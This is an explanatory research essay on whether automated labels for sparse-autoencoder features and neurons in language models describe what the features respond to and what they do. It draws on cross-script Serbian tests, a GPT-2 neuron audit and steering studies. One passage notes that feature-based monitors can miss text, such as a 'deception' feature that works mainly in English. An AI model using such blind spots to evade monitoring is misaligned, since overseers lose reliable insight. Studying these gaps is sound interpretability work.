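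Each sentence also had a paraphrase, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in English and translated into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases, 91 percent of the Russian and 71 percent of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, typically by changing one to three words.

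Karne ran all these texts through Gemma-3-27B and used SAEs with 16,384 features each. The similarity between a Serbian sentence's two versions averaged 0.73 across all layers. If both versions activate the same number of features, this means about 84 percent of the features active in one script are also active in the other.

To test labels, Karne looked for features active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which differ in language, script and wording. The feature's label on Neuronpedia also had to describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language. Each pair of a qualifying feature and sentence was one test case. Karne counted a miss when the feature was inactive on another version of the sentence. The table gives the miss rates at the four layers for which Neuronpedia has labels, using labels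 written by Claude Sonnet.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, the two Serbian scripts have nearly the same miss rate. By layer 53, features miss the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Between the same two layers, the miss rate for English paraphrases falls by half.

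One of the missed sentences says that Timbuktu, now a poor town, still attracts tourists and has an airport. A feature labeled "airport" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. In a few cases, a feature was active on the Cyrillic version but not on the Latin one. For example, a "ceremony" feature did this on a sentence about crowds in Rome watching a ceremony on large screens.

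The pattern is similar in smaller models. In Gemma-3-12B, the ratio between the scripts reaches 1.33 at the deepest layer tested. In Gemma-3-1B it reaches only 1.18, but its features miss Serbian much more often in both scripts, 54 percent of the time on average. The Cyrillic disadvantage in the 27B model appears in every group of topics, with ratios from 1.14 for science and technology to 1.23 for history and geography.

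### The gap on the delta scale

We can apply the same arithmetic to the layer 53 figures as to the question about crying. English paraphrases activate the feature 92.7 percent of the time, so the odds are 92.7/7.3 = 12.7. For Serbian Cyrillic they are 65.4/34.6 = 1.89. The odds ratio is 12.7/1.89 = 6.7, and the delta is −2.35 × ln 6.7, or about −4.5.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Delta |
|---|---|---|
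| English and Russian | 2.3 | −2.0 |
| English and Serbian Latin | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| English and Serbian Cyrillic | 6.7 | −4.5 |
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | 1.5 | −1.0 |

By ETS standards, −4.5 is very large, but this calculation is only an illustration because it pools 1,392 test cases from 555 features into a single pair of rates. A real Mantel–Haenszel analysis would compare texts at each level of the labelled concept and combine the results, but Karne's data include no measure of that level. Pooling also distorts the odds ratio when some features are much more reliable than others.

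The last row is the cleanest comparison because the words are identical, and its delta is at the border between negligible and moderate. The evidence is therefore strongest for the smallest of the gaps between English and Serbian Cyrillic. The large gaps need a closer look at how Karne chose the features.

### Features that had already worked in English and Russian

In an earlier version of the paper, Karne called the selection deliberately strict, arguing that features that had already carried over from English to Russian tracked meaning to some extent, so their failures in Serbian should give a conservative estimate of failures in features generally. In the latest version, Karne drops this argument, treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds, and says that the ratio between the two Serbian scripts is unaffected.

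A feature that responds to a sentence in both English and Russian probably does better in Serbian than one that works only in English, so the Serbian miss rate may well be an underestimate. But selecting features this way lowers the English and Russian miss rates even more directly, which widens the gap between them and the Serbian rate.

Suppose a feature has a 0.8 probability of responding to a sentence's content in any given language, independently of the other languages. When it responds, it is active on 95 percent of wordings, and otherwise it is never active. The feature therefore misses 24 percent of texts in every language, since 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

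If we now keep only the cases where the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, its miss rate falls to 5 percent for English paraphrases and Russian originals but stays at 24 percent for Serbian. The odds ratio between English and Serbian is now 6, and the delta is −4.2, even though no language was at a disadvantage before this selection.

Real features don't behave so independently across languages, and the Russian miss rate in Karne's study was twice the English one despite the selection, so some of the gap between Serbian and English is probably real. But the headline comparison, in which features miss Serbian about four times as often as English, doesn't show how much.

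The ratio between the scripts is much harder to explain this way. One of the two selection texts is in Latin script and the other in Cyrillic. Russian is also more closely related to Serbian than English is, so the selection should, if anything, favour features that work in Cyrillic Serbian, but the features still did worse there.

Karne's dataset is already sufficient for a fairer comparison. A researcher could select features using Serbian Cyrillic and Russian, test them on English, and then repeat this with every other pair of languages. If English still had the fewest misses on features selected without it, the gap would be far more convincing.

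The trend with depth also needs care, because each layer has its own SAE and the rows of the table therefore describe different features. The early features were also less selective. At layer 16, features were active on about 22 percent of unrelated sentences, compared with 4 to 6 percent at layer 53. A feature that is active on nearly everything seldom misses in any language, which could hide a gap between languages in the early layers. Selectivity can't be the whole explanation, though, because more selective features should also miss English more often, and they missed it less often.

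### What counts as a miss

The wording of the labels affected these results only by determining which features entered the test. After that, the miss rates depended only on the features' activity, so shuffling the labels among the features that passed would leave every miss rate unchanged. Chen's control for fuzzing scores would therefore find no difference between right and wrong labels here.

For the same reason, the close agreement between the two labelling models means little. With labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was 1.36 instead of 1.35. Karne suggests that the fault lies in the features and not in either labeller. That is probably true, but the two figures come from overlapping sets of features and the same sentences, so they could hardly have differed much. Karne also calculated the ratios without filtering the labels, and they were again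 similar.

Testing a label requires knowing whether the sentence contains the labelled concept. Karne, the only judge, checked this for 60 misses, 15 from each layer. In 92 percent of cases, the label at least partly described the texts that activated the feature most strongly. The missed sentence at least partly contained the concept in only 58 percent of cases, and clearly contained it in 42 percent.

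One missed sentence says that negotiators tried to resolve a situation but that the prisoners' demands were unclear. The feature's label, "emergency preparedness", hardly fits this sentence. Going by the label, the feature should have been inactive on all four versions, but it was inactive only on the Cyrillic one. The label is incomplete in a case like this, and an English reader could have discovered that without knowing Serbian.

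The true miss rate, among sentences that contain the labelled concept, depends on how often the concept is present in the hits, which nobody has measured. In Serbian Cyrillic, 1,000 test cases at layer 53 would produce about 346 misses and 654 hits. If 58 percent of the misses contain the concept, or about 200 cases, and 58 percent of the hits do too, the true miss rate is still 35 percent. If 80 percent of the hits contain it, or about 520 cases, the rate falls to 200/720, or 28 percent. Karne checked only misses, so either figure is possible.

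Another difficulty is that Karne recorded activity only at the final token of each sentence. A feature that responded to "aerodrom" in the middle of a Serbian sentence but was inactive by the full stop would count as having missed the word. Serbian word order is fairly free, so a translation may well end on different words from the English. Karne chose the final token because the alternatives worked badly for comparing whole sets of features. Averages over all tokens were erratic, and counting a feature as active if it was active on any token made nearly all texts look alike.

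That is a sensible reason to compare sets of features, but a label such as "airport" doesn't predict that the feature will be active at the end of a sentence. To test a single feature, a researcher could check for it on every token and compare the result with unrelated sentences. Word order can't explain the gap between the two scripts, because it is the same in both.

### Three explanations for a gap

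A feature may be less active on Serbian text because it is narrower than its label, because the test texts differ in meaning, or because the concept has different boundaries in the two languages. Karne's data are more useful for assessing the first two explanations than the last.

A faulty translation could easily produce a miss. The native speakers compared each paraphrase with the original in the same language, so they did not check the professional Serbian translations against the English. But Karne also measured misses on the Serbian paraphrases, which came from a different translator. At layer 53 the features missed 24.8 percent of these in Latin and 33.6 percent in Cyrillic, within about a point of the rates for the professional translations. Mistakes by two different translators are unlikely to have produced such similar rates.

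Miss rates were about three percentage points higher for the paraphrases that needed correcting than for those the native speakers accepted. This difference could be chance, and it is much too small to explain the gap with English. Bilingual readers could compare each English sentence with its Serbian version and mark differences in meaning. If translation errors caused the gap, removing the marked sentences would shrink it.

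A separate problem is that a concept's boundaries can vary between languages even when every translation is good. Suppose a feature has the label "security" and responds to English sentences about locks and guards but not to those about seat belts. English speakers might see the concept in only half of a set of German sentences about "Sicherheit", which can also mean safety, while German speakers might see it in all of them. There is then no neutral value of $c$ on which to match the texts, much as "civil disobedience" had no single meaning for the survey's respondents in America and Europe.

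Ratings from native speakers would show whether the feature or its label is at fault. Speakers of each language would separately judge how strongly a text expresses the concept, without seeing the feature's activity. If the feature follows Serbian speakers' ratings on Serbian texts and English speakers' ratings on English texts, the English label is a poor guide to what Serbian speakers mean by the word, and the feature itself isn't failing in Serbian.

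If raters in both languages agree that the concept is present but the feature is inactive on the Serbian version, the feature is narrower than its label. Comparing the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and Latin script comes close to isolating this case, because it involves no translation or change of language. The alphabets might have different associations for readers, but this seems unlikely to affect a sentence about an airport.

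Karne suggests that features work less well on a form of writing when the model saw less of it in training. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of pages in a large web archive, Russian of 6 to 7 percent and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent. A 2016 estimate puts about 70 percent of Serbian usage in Latin script. The miss rates are higher for the less common forms of writing, as Karne's explanation predicts. But these figures are for the web, not Gemma's training data, and with only four forms of writing to compare, other explanations could also fit.

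Serbian Cyrillic takes about 2.3 tokens per word, Serbian Latin 2.0 and English 1.2, so the model has to build each Cyrillic word from more pieces. Karne found that differences in token count explained only 3 percent of the variation in how similar the two scripts' active features were, but that test covered whole sets of features rather than the misses. A better test would use a model trained on more Cyrillic than Latin Serbian. If frequency is the cause, the gap between the scripts should reverse.

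It would also help to know which features are active instead. Karne notes that a more general feature may take over when a specific one fails. Or the SAE might have a second "airport" feature that responds mainly to Cyrillic, similar to the separate "state" feature in DECODE. Someone monitoring the model could then watch both features. If no other feature responds, the SAE has no feature to watch for Cyrillic text, and Karne's example of a "deception" feature that works mainly in English becomes a serious worry.

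In either case, the label needs a note on where it applies. Karne proposes that labelling pipelines either give the explainer texts in several languages or flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. No one has tested either remedy yet. A flag seems safer, because an explainer given texts about airports in four languages would probably still write "airport".

### Models for a feature that is on or off

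The model for the question about crying does not suit Karne's data, because it assumes that answers rise in a straight line, whereas a feature here is either active or inactive. When questions have only a few ordered answers, researchers often test the thresholds between those answers as a separate step, as *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18* does. The usual models also need several questions that measure the same thing, but a label normally belongs to one feature. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) introduces the subject in terms of multi-item surveys.

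Logistic regression is a better fit. Briggs describes a version for test questions that carries over easily:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2g+\beta_3cg$$

Here $c$ is the rated strength of the concept in the text, and $g$ is 0 for English and 1 for Serbian. If $\beta_2$ is negative and $\beta_3$ is 0, the feature's odds of being active are lower in Serbian by the same factor at every level of the concept, which is uniform DIF. A $\beta_2$ of −1.9 would correspond to the delta of −4.5 in the earlier illustration. If $\beta_3$ is not 0, the gap depends on how strongly the text expresses the concept. For instance, a feature might be active on a Serbian article about airport security but not on a passing mention of an airport.

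The three levels of invariance have rough counterparts in this model. Activity should rise with $c$ in both languages. If it doesn't in one of them, the feature isn't tracking the concept in that language. Metric invariance would correspond to $\beta_3=0$, and scalar invariance would also require $\beta_2=0$. An analysis of many features together would also have to allow for differences between features and between sentences, because each of Karne's sentences appears in several test cases.

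The ratings of $c$ have to come from people, or at least from a source outside the SAE. Test designers often match people by their total score, but Briggs points out that if every question on a test is biased against a group, the total score is biased too, and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias. Matching sentences by their combined score on all the features with similar labels could have the same problem. Scarce training data could plausibly weaken all the "airport" features in Cyrillic at once. The Cyrillic sentence would then get a low combined score, and a researcher would mistake it for a sentence with less about airports in it.

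A researcher could also keep the activation values instead of reducing them to on and off. The SAEs in Karne's study output zero whenever a feature's value is below that feature's threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of about 40 percent would switch off half of the active features. A miss in Cyrillic may therefore be a moderately weaker response that fell below the threshold, and the values before thresholding would show how strong it was.

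## GPT-2 neurons: whether a label describes what a feature does

A feature could be active on texts about airports in every language and script and still have no effect on what the model writes about them. Tests of invariance would not reveal this, because they only compare which texts activate the feature. Survey researchers have a similar problem, since two people can interpret a question differently and tick the same box, and the statistics will not show the difference. One way to detect it is a cognitive interview, in which an interviewer asks people how they arrived at their answers.

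### Asking people how they got there

In a cognitive interview, the respondent answers a draft question and explains the answer. The interviewer may ask the respondent to think aloud or use prepared follow-up questions such as "Who did you count as part of your household?" Suppose two people both say that three people live in their household. One has counted a daughter who is away at university, and the other has left out a lodger. The follow-up question reveals that they defined "household" differently.

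Harkness and colleagues recommend these interviews for examining difficult items in depth and for finding terms that some groups don't understand. One of their examples comes from focus groups, a related method in which several people discuss the questions together. In groups checking the Spanish translation of a US survey on health and sexual behaviour, participants did not know some terms for sexual organs and behaviours that had previously seemed unproblematic. Translators and reviewers who know a word can easily overlook that others don't.

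Behr and Braun applied the same idea in their web survey, where follow-up questions revealed that some people had read "Nachbarschaft" as their neighbours.

Researchers can test what a feature does by changing its activation and seeing how the model's output changes. Anthropic did this when it changed a rabbit to a mouse in an NLA explanation. Researchers had already tried something similar on OpenAI's neuron labels in 2023.

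### An audit of 300 labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, more than OpenAI had announced but only 0.6 percent of the total. They drew 300 of these neurons at random.

Their observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that contain the labelled concept and on no others. They treat a label $E$ as a set of words and phrases, written $[\![E]\!]$. The label is correct if, for every test string $q$,

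$$a(q)>0\iff q\in[\![E]\!]$$

where $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence around each one. For the opposite kind of error, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted the label. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones, which were fewer than 5 percent.

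On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the words that fitted their labels, and only 50 percent of the words that activated them fitted the labels. The F1 score was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real labels were informative, but they were wrong far more often than their simulation scores suggested.

One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days it missed did not follow "on", as in a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved". The neuron apparently responds more to a phrase pattern than to days of the week. Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, stayed about as active when the researchers replaced "negligible" with "drastic" or "modest" with "monumental".

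The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. This is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems, because all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

### Swapping a neuron's value

The other test in the audit checks whether the model uses the neuron to carry the concept. It needs a task that depends on the concept and that GPT-2 XL already does correctly, such as naming capitals:

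1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and record the neuron's activation, $z$.
2. Run it on "The capital of Canada is", but replace the neuron's activation with $z$.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Ottawa".

If $s$ is the prompt about France, $b$ the one about Canada and $\tau$ the model's answer, the test requires

$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

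where $M_{a\leftarrow z}$ is the model with the neuron's activation replaced. Huang and colleagues designed two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and used 256 pairs of prompts for each task.

Changing a single neuron did not have the expected effect on any task tested. The researchers therefore swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, chosen by their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by how well each neuron's measured activation picked out the relevant words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but neurons chosen by measured activation had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that ranked highest on this measure accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect.

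Measured activation is also evidence only about inputs, yet using it identified neurons that mattered. So much of the problem seems to be that the labels misdescribed what activated the neurons, rather than that activation was unrelated to effects. The comparison somewhat favours measured activation, because it used words from the tasks.

The failure of single neurons is also less surprising if a model uses hundreds of neurons together to represent a country. Changing one of them will then seldom change the model's answer from Ottawa to Paris, even if that neuron's label is accurate. SAE features are supposed to be better units than single neurons, so researchers have since asked whether the labels of these features describe what the features do.

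### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the usual labels, written from activating texts, with labels written from a feature's effects. They obtained these effects in two ways. Vocabulary projection treats the feature's direction $v$ as if it were the model's final activation and calculates a score for every token:

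$$w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token scores. The highest entries in $w$ correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The other method, token change, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from the resulting list of tokens.

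The researchers then ran two tests on each label. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random features. A judge model read the three sets of steered text and had to pick the one that matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

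Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from effects did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally worked best. For Gemma 2 2B, it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test.

Both tests are fairly lenient. A label can pass the output test by matching the steered text better than it matches the output of two unrelated features, so an over-broad label could easily pass. The tests can still show that a label describes the wrong side of a feature, which is the main question here.

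Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features:

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Effect label is a more general version of the activation label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only features whose labels had passed both tests. The shares might therefore be quite different for features in general.

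### Business competition and war

One feature in the same study is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war. The two fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". With invented texts, the activation side might look like this:

| Text | Feature active? | Fits "business competition"? | Fits "war"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival airlines cut their fares again | yes | yes | no |
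| Two banks are chasing the same clients | yes | yes | no |
| The army crossed the border at dawn | no | no | yes |
| She baked bread on Sunday | no | no | no |

The label "business competition" matches both activating texts and neither of the other two, for a balanced accuracy of 1. The label "war" matches neither activating text and wrongly matches one of the other two, for a balanced accuracy of (0/2 + 1/2)/2 = 0.25, so a detection test would reject it.

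Now suppose that forcing the feature on raises the model's score for the next word "war" by 2 and leaves the other scores alone. If "war" had probability $p$ before, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, whatever the prompt.

| Prompt | Probability of "war" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The supermarkets are in a price | 20% | 65% |
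| The offer has started a bidding | 5% | 28% |
| She baked some | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Someone who wants to steer the model needs to know that the feature promotes "war", since the label "business competition" would lead them to expect more text about companies. But the label "war" alone would suggest that the feature helps the model write about armies, though it isn't active on such text. A fuller label would be "active on business rivalry; promotes 'war', as in 'price war'".

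The table also shows why an effect can depend heavily on the prompt. The same push more than triples the probability of "war" after "price" but would have no visible effect on most samples of text about baking.

### Whether label scores predict steering

If features with good labels also had strong and predictable effects, researchers could use label scores to choose features for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's average label score with its average steering score. A judge model graded the steered text on whether it expressed the intended concept, was fluent and followed the instruction.

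The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if label quality and steering were unrelated. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and not clearly present among the least sparse. The rankings compare averages for whole SAEs, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether a particular label predicts what its feature will do.

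Wang and colleagues also report that the relation disappears (−0.07) once they select the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token. But this figure compares label scores with each SAE's percentage gain in steering from selection, not with how well it steered afterwards. An SAE that already steered well has less room to gain, so the figure is weak evidence that labels and steering are unrelated among the selected features.

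In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that individual features in Gemma 2 promote most directly. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on its list. Its output score measures how much forcing the feature on raises the probability of the list's highest-ranked token. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones.

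Arad and colleagues report that steering results are two to three times as good after filtering out features with low output scores, but this compares their best results with another team's unfiltered ones. Their own results improved with filtering from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (about 1.2 times). Output scores are still useful for choosing features, but the gain is smaller than reported.

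A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. One feature is active on "primary" and has forms of that word among its leading tokens. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is near zero. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The output score did not reflect this effect because "school" was not among the feature's leading tokens. This is another feature that needs two labels, one for "primary" and one for the words that tend to follow it.

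The same gap appears when AI agents search for features. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several agents found features that separated texts almost perfectly by activation, but very few of these features steered the model reliably. None of these studies tests exactly whether a faithful label predicts an effect, because they measure averages, token lists or how well a feature sorts texts. Together, their results still make it unsafe to assume that a faithful label predicts an effect.

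### Why activation evidence can't settle the matter

Suppose two features always have the same activation as each other, and the model's output depends only on feature 2. A researcher who plots the output against feature 1 finds a perfect line with a slope of 1, but raising feature 1 alone does not change the output. More text of the same kind would not help the researcher tell which feature affects the output, because the two activations would still be equal.

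*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives this example and proves a more general result. Natural texts only show how the output changes along the combinations of activations that occur in them. An intervention can push the model in a direction those texts never cover, and then activations and outputs alone don't determine the size or sign of the effect. The argument also applies to a label score, which uses even less information because it doesn't involve the model's output.

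With access to the model's weights, a researcher can calculate its local sensitivity instead. For an edit $\Delta$ to the activations $H$, the predicted average change in output $F$ is

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right]$$

which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested such predictions by setting single features to zero in four models. The sensitivity calculation got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a regression on activations. The low figures don't mean that the regression usually pointed the wrong way. A prediction of no change counted as an error, and the regression looked only at the final token, where many of the features were inactive.

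Features that look alike can also have different effects. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), researchers at Anthropic, describe two features that are both active on "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer to "Red", but suppressing the other made no difference. That other feature concerned colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

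Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of these look-alike features, each with one feature that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the top activating texts. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes barely improved the score, to 0.446. Also adding the later features that each one feeds into improved it to 0.355. The test was small and its groups were deliberately difficult, but the result suggests that even a label based on promoted tokens may be too coarse to separate similar features.

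### When removing a feature changes nothing

An intervention can fail because the researcher chose the wrong prompt, as with the colour-code feature, or because other features have the same effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features that respond to particular names, in a task where the model has to supply the right name. Removing one feature lowered the model's preference for the name that feature responds to by an average of 0.67 on the logit scale, which roughly halves the odds. But removing fifteen together left 98 percent of the model's answers correct.

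The features therefore contributed to the answers without being necessary for them. A test that only recorded whether the answer changed would have found almost no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) similarly reports that removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to. They preferred to strengthen features, because spare copies of a feature can mask its removal but not an added signal.

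Strengthening a feature may create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the edited direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. Copying the direction from another prompt passed the signal from the first part to the second. This changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using, so the change didn't show how the model ordinarily reaches its answer.

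### Which uses need which claim

A label that describes only what activates a feature can be correct even though it leaves out the feature's effects. "Business competition" accurately describes the texts that activate the "war" feature, and that is enough for someone using the feature to find articles about price cuts. Guo and colleagues similarly consider activation statistics useful for finding candidates but not for predicting the effects of interventions. A feature's effects also vary with the prompt and the strength of the intervention, so a label may not be able to describe them completely.

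Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, set a stricter standard. They score each label on three measures of activation and on "faithfulness", by which they mean success in steering. If the concept appears in a share $R_0$ of texts with the feature switched off and in a share $R_{\max}$ at the most effective strength, the score is

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1-R_0}$$

or zero if steering never increases the share. With shares of 10 and 55 percent, it is 0.5. "Business competition" could do well on the first three measures and badly on this one. The low score would be a useful warning to anyone planning to steer, but it would not make the label false as a description of inputs.

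The objection is right about what such a label means, but not about how people use it. According to Arad and colleagues, researchers typically choose features for steering from labels based on activating texts. A label such as "war" doesn't specify whether it describes the text a feature is active on or the output it promotes, so separate fields for "active on" and "promotes" would help. Some people who labelled the verb-agreement features already made this distinction, with labels such as "promotes plural verbs".

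| Use of the label | What has to be true | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or monitoring texts | The feature is active on these texts and few others | Unseen texts, including hard counterexamples |
| Steering | Strengthening the feature produces this content | Steered text from varied prompts, with a comparison method and a check for side effects |
| Explaining an answer | The model used the feature to reach this answer | An intervention on the same prompt, with checks for other routes |

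The last two rows both involve interventions, but they require different tests because a feature can be useful for controlling the model without being part of its usual reasoning. It may also be hard to control the model through a feature it does use, since other features can replace that one.

### Effects are not reports

A respondent in a cognitive interview can explain how they understood a question, for example by saying, "I thought you meant my neighbours." An intervention on a feature only changes the model's behaviour, and a researcher still has to interpret the change. When Gemma repeated "school", the feature might have stood for schools or for the word "primary", and Arad and colleagues needed the texts that activated it to tell which. The researcher's interpretation is also a label, so it too can be too broad or incomplete.

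Asking the model in ordinary language why it gave an answer would look more like an interview. Researchers would have to check the reply against the model's internal activity too, because the whole model produces it, including the feature in question.

Interventions have an advantage over self-reports, since people may be mistaken about why they gave an answer. But researchers have to watch how strong the intervention is. Arad and colleagues calculated output scores by adding ten times the strongest feature activation in the prompt, and the effect of such a large addition may differ from what the feature contributes in normal use.
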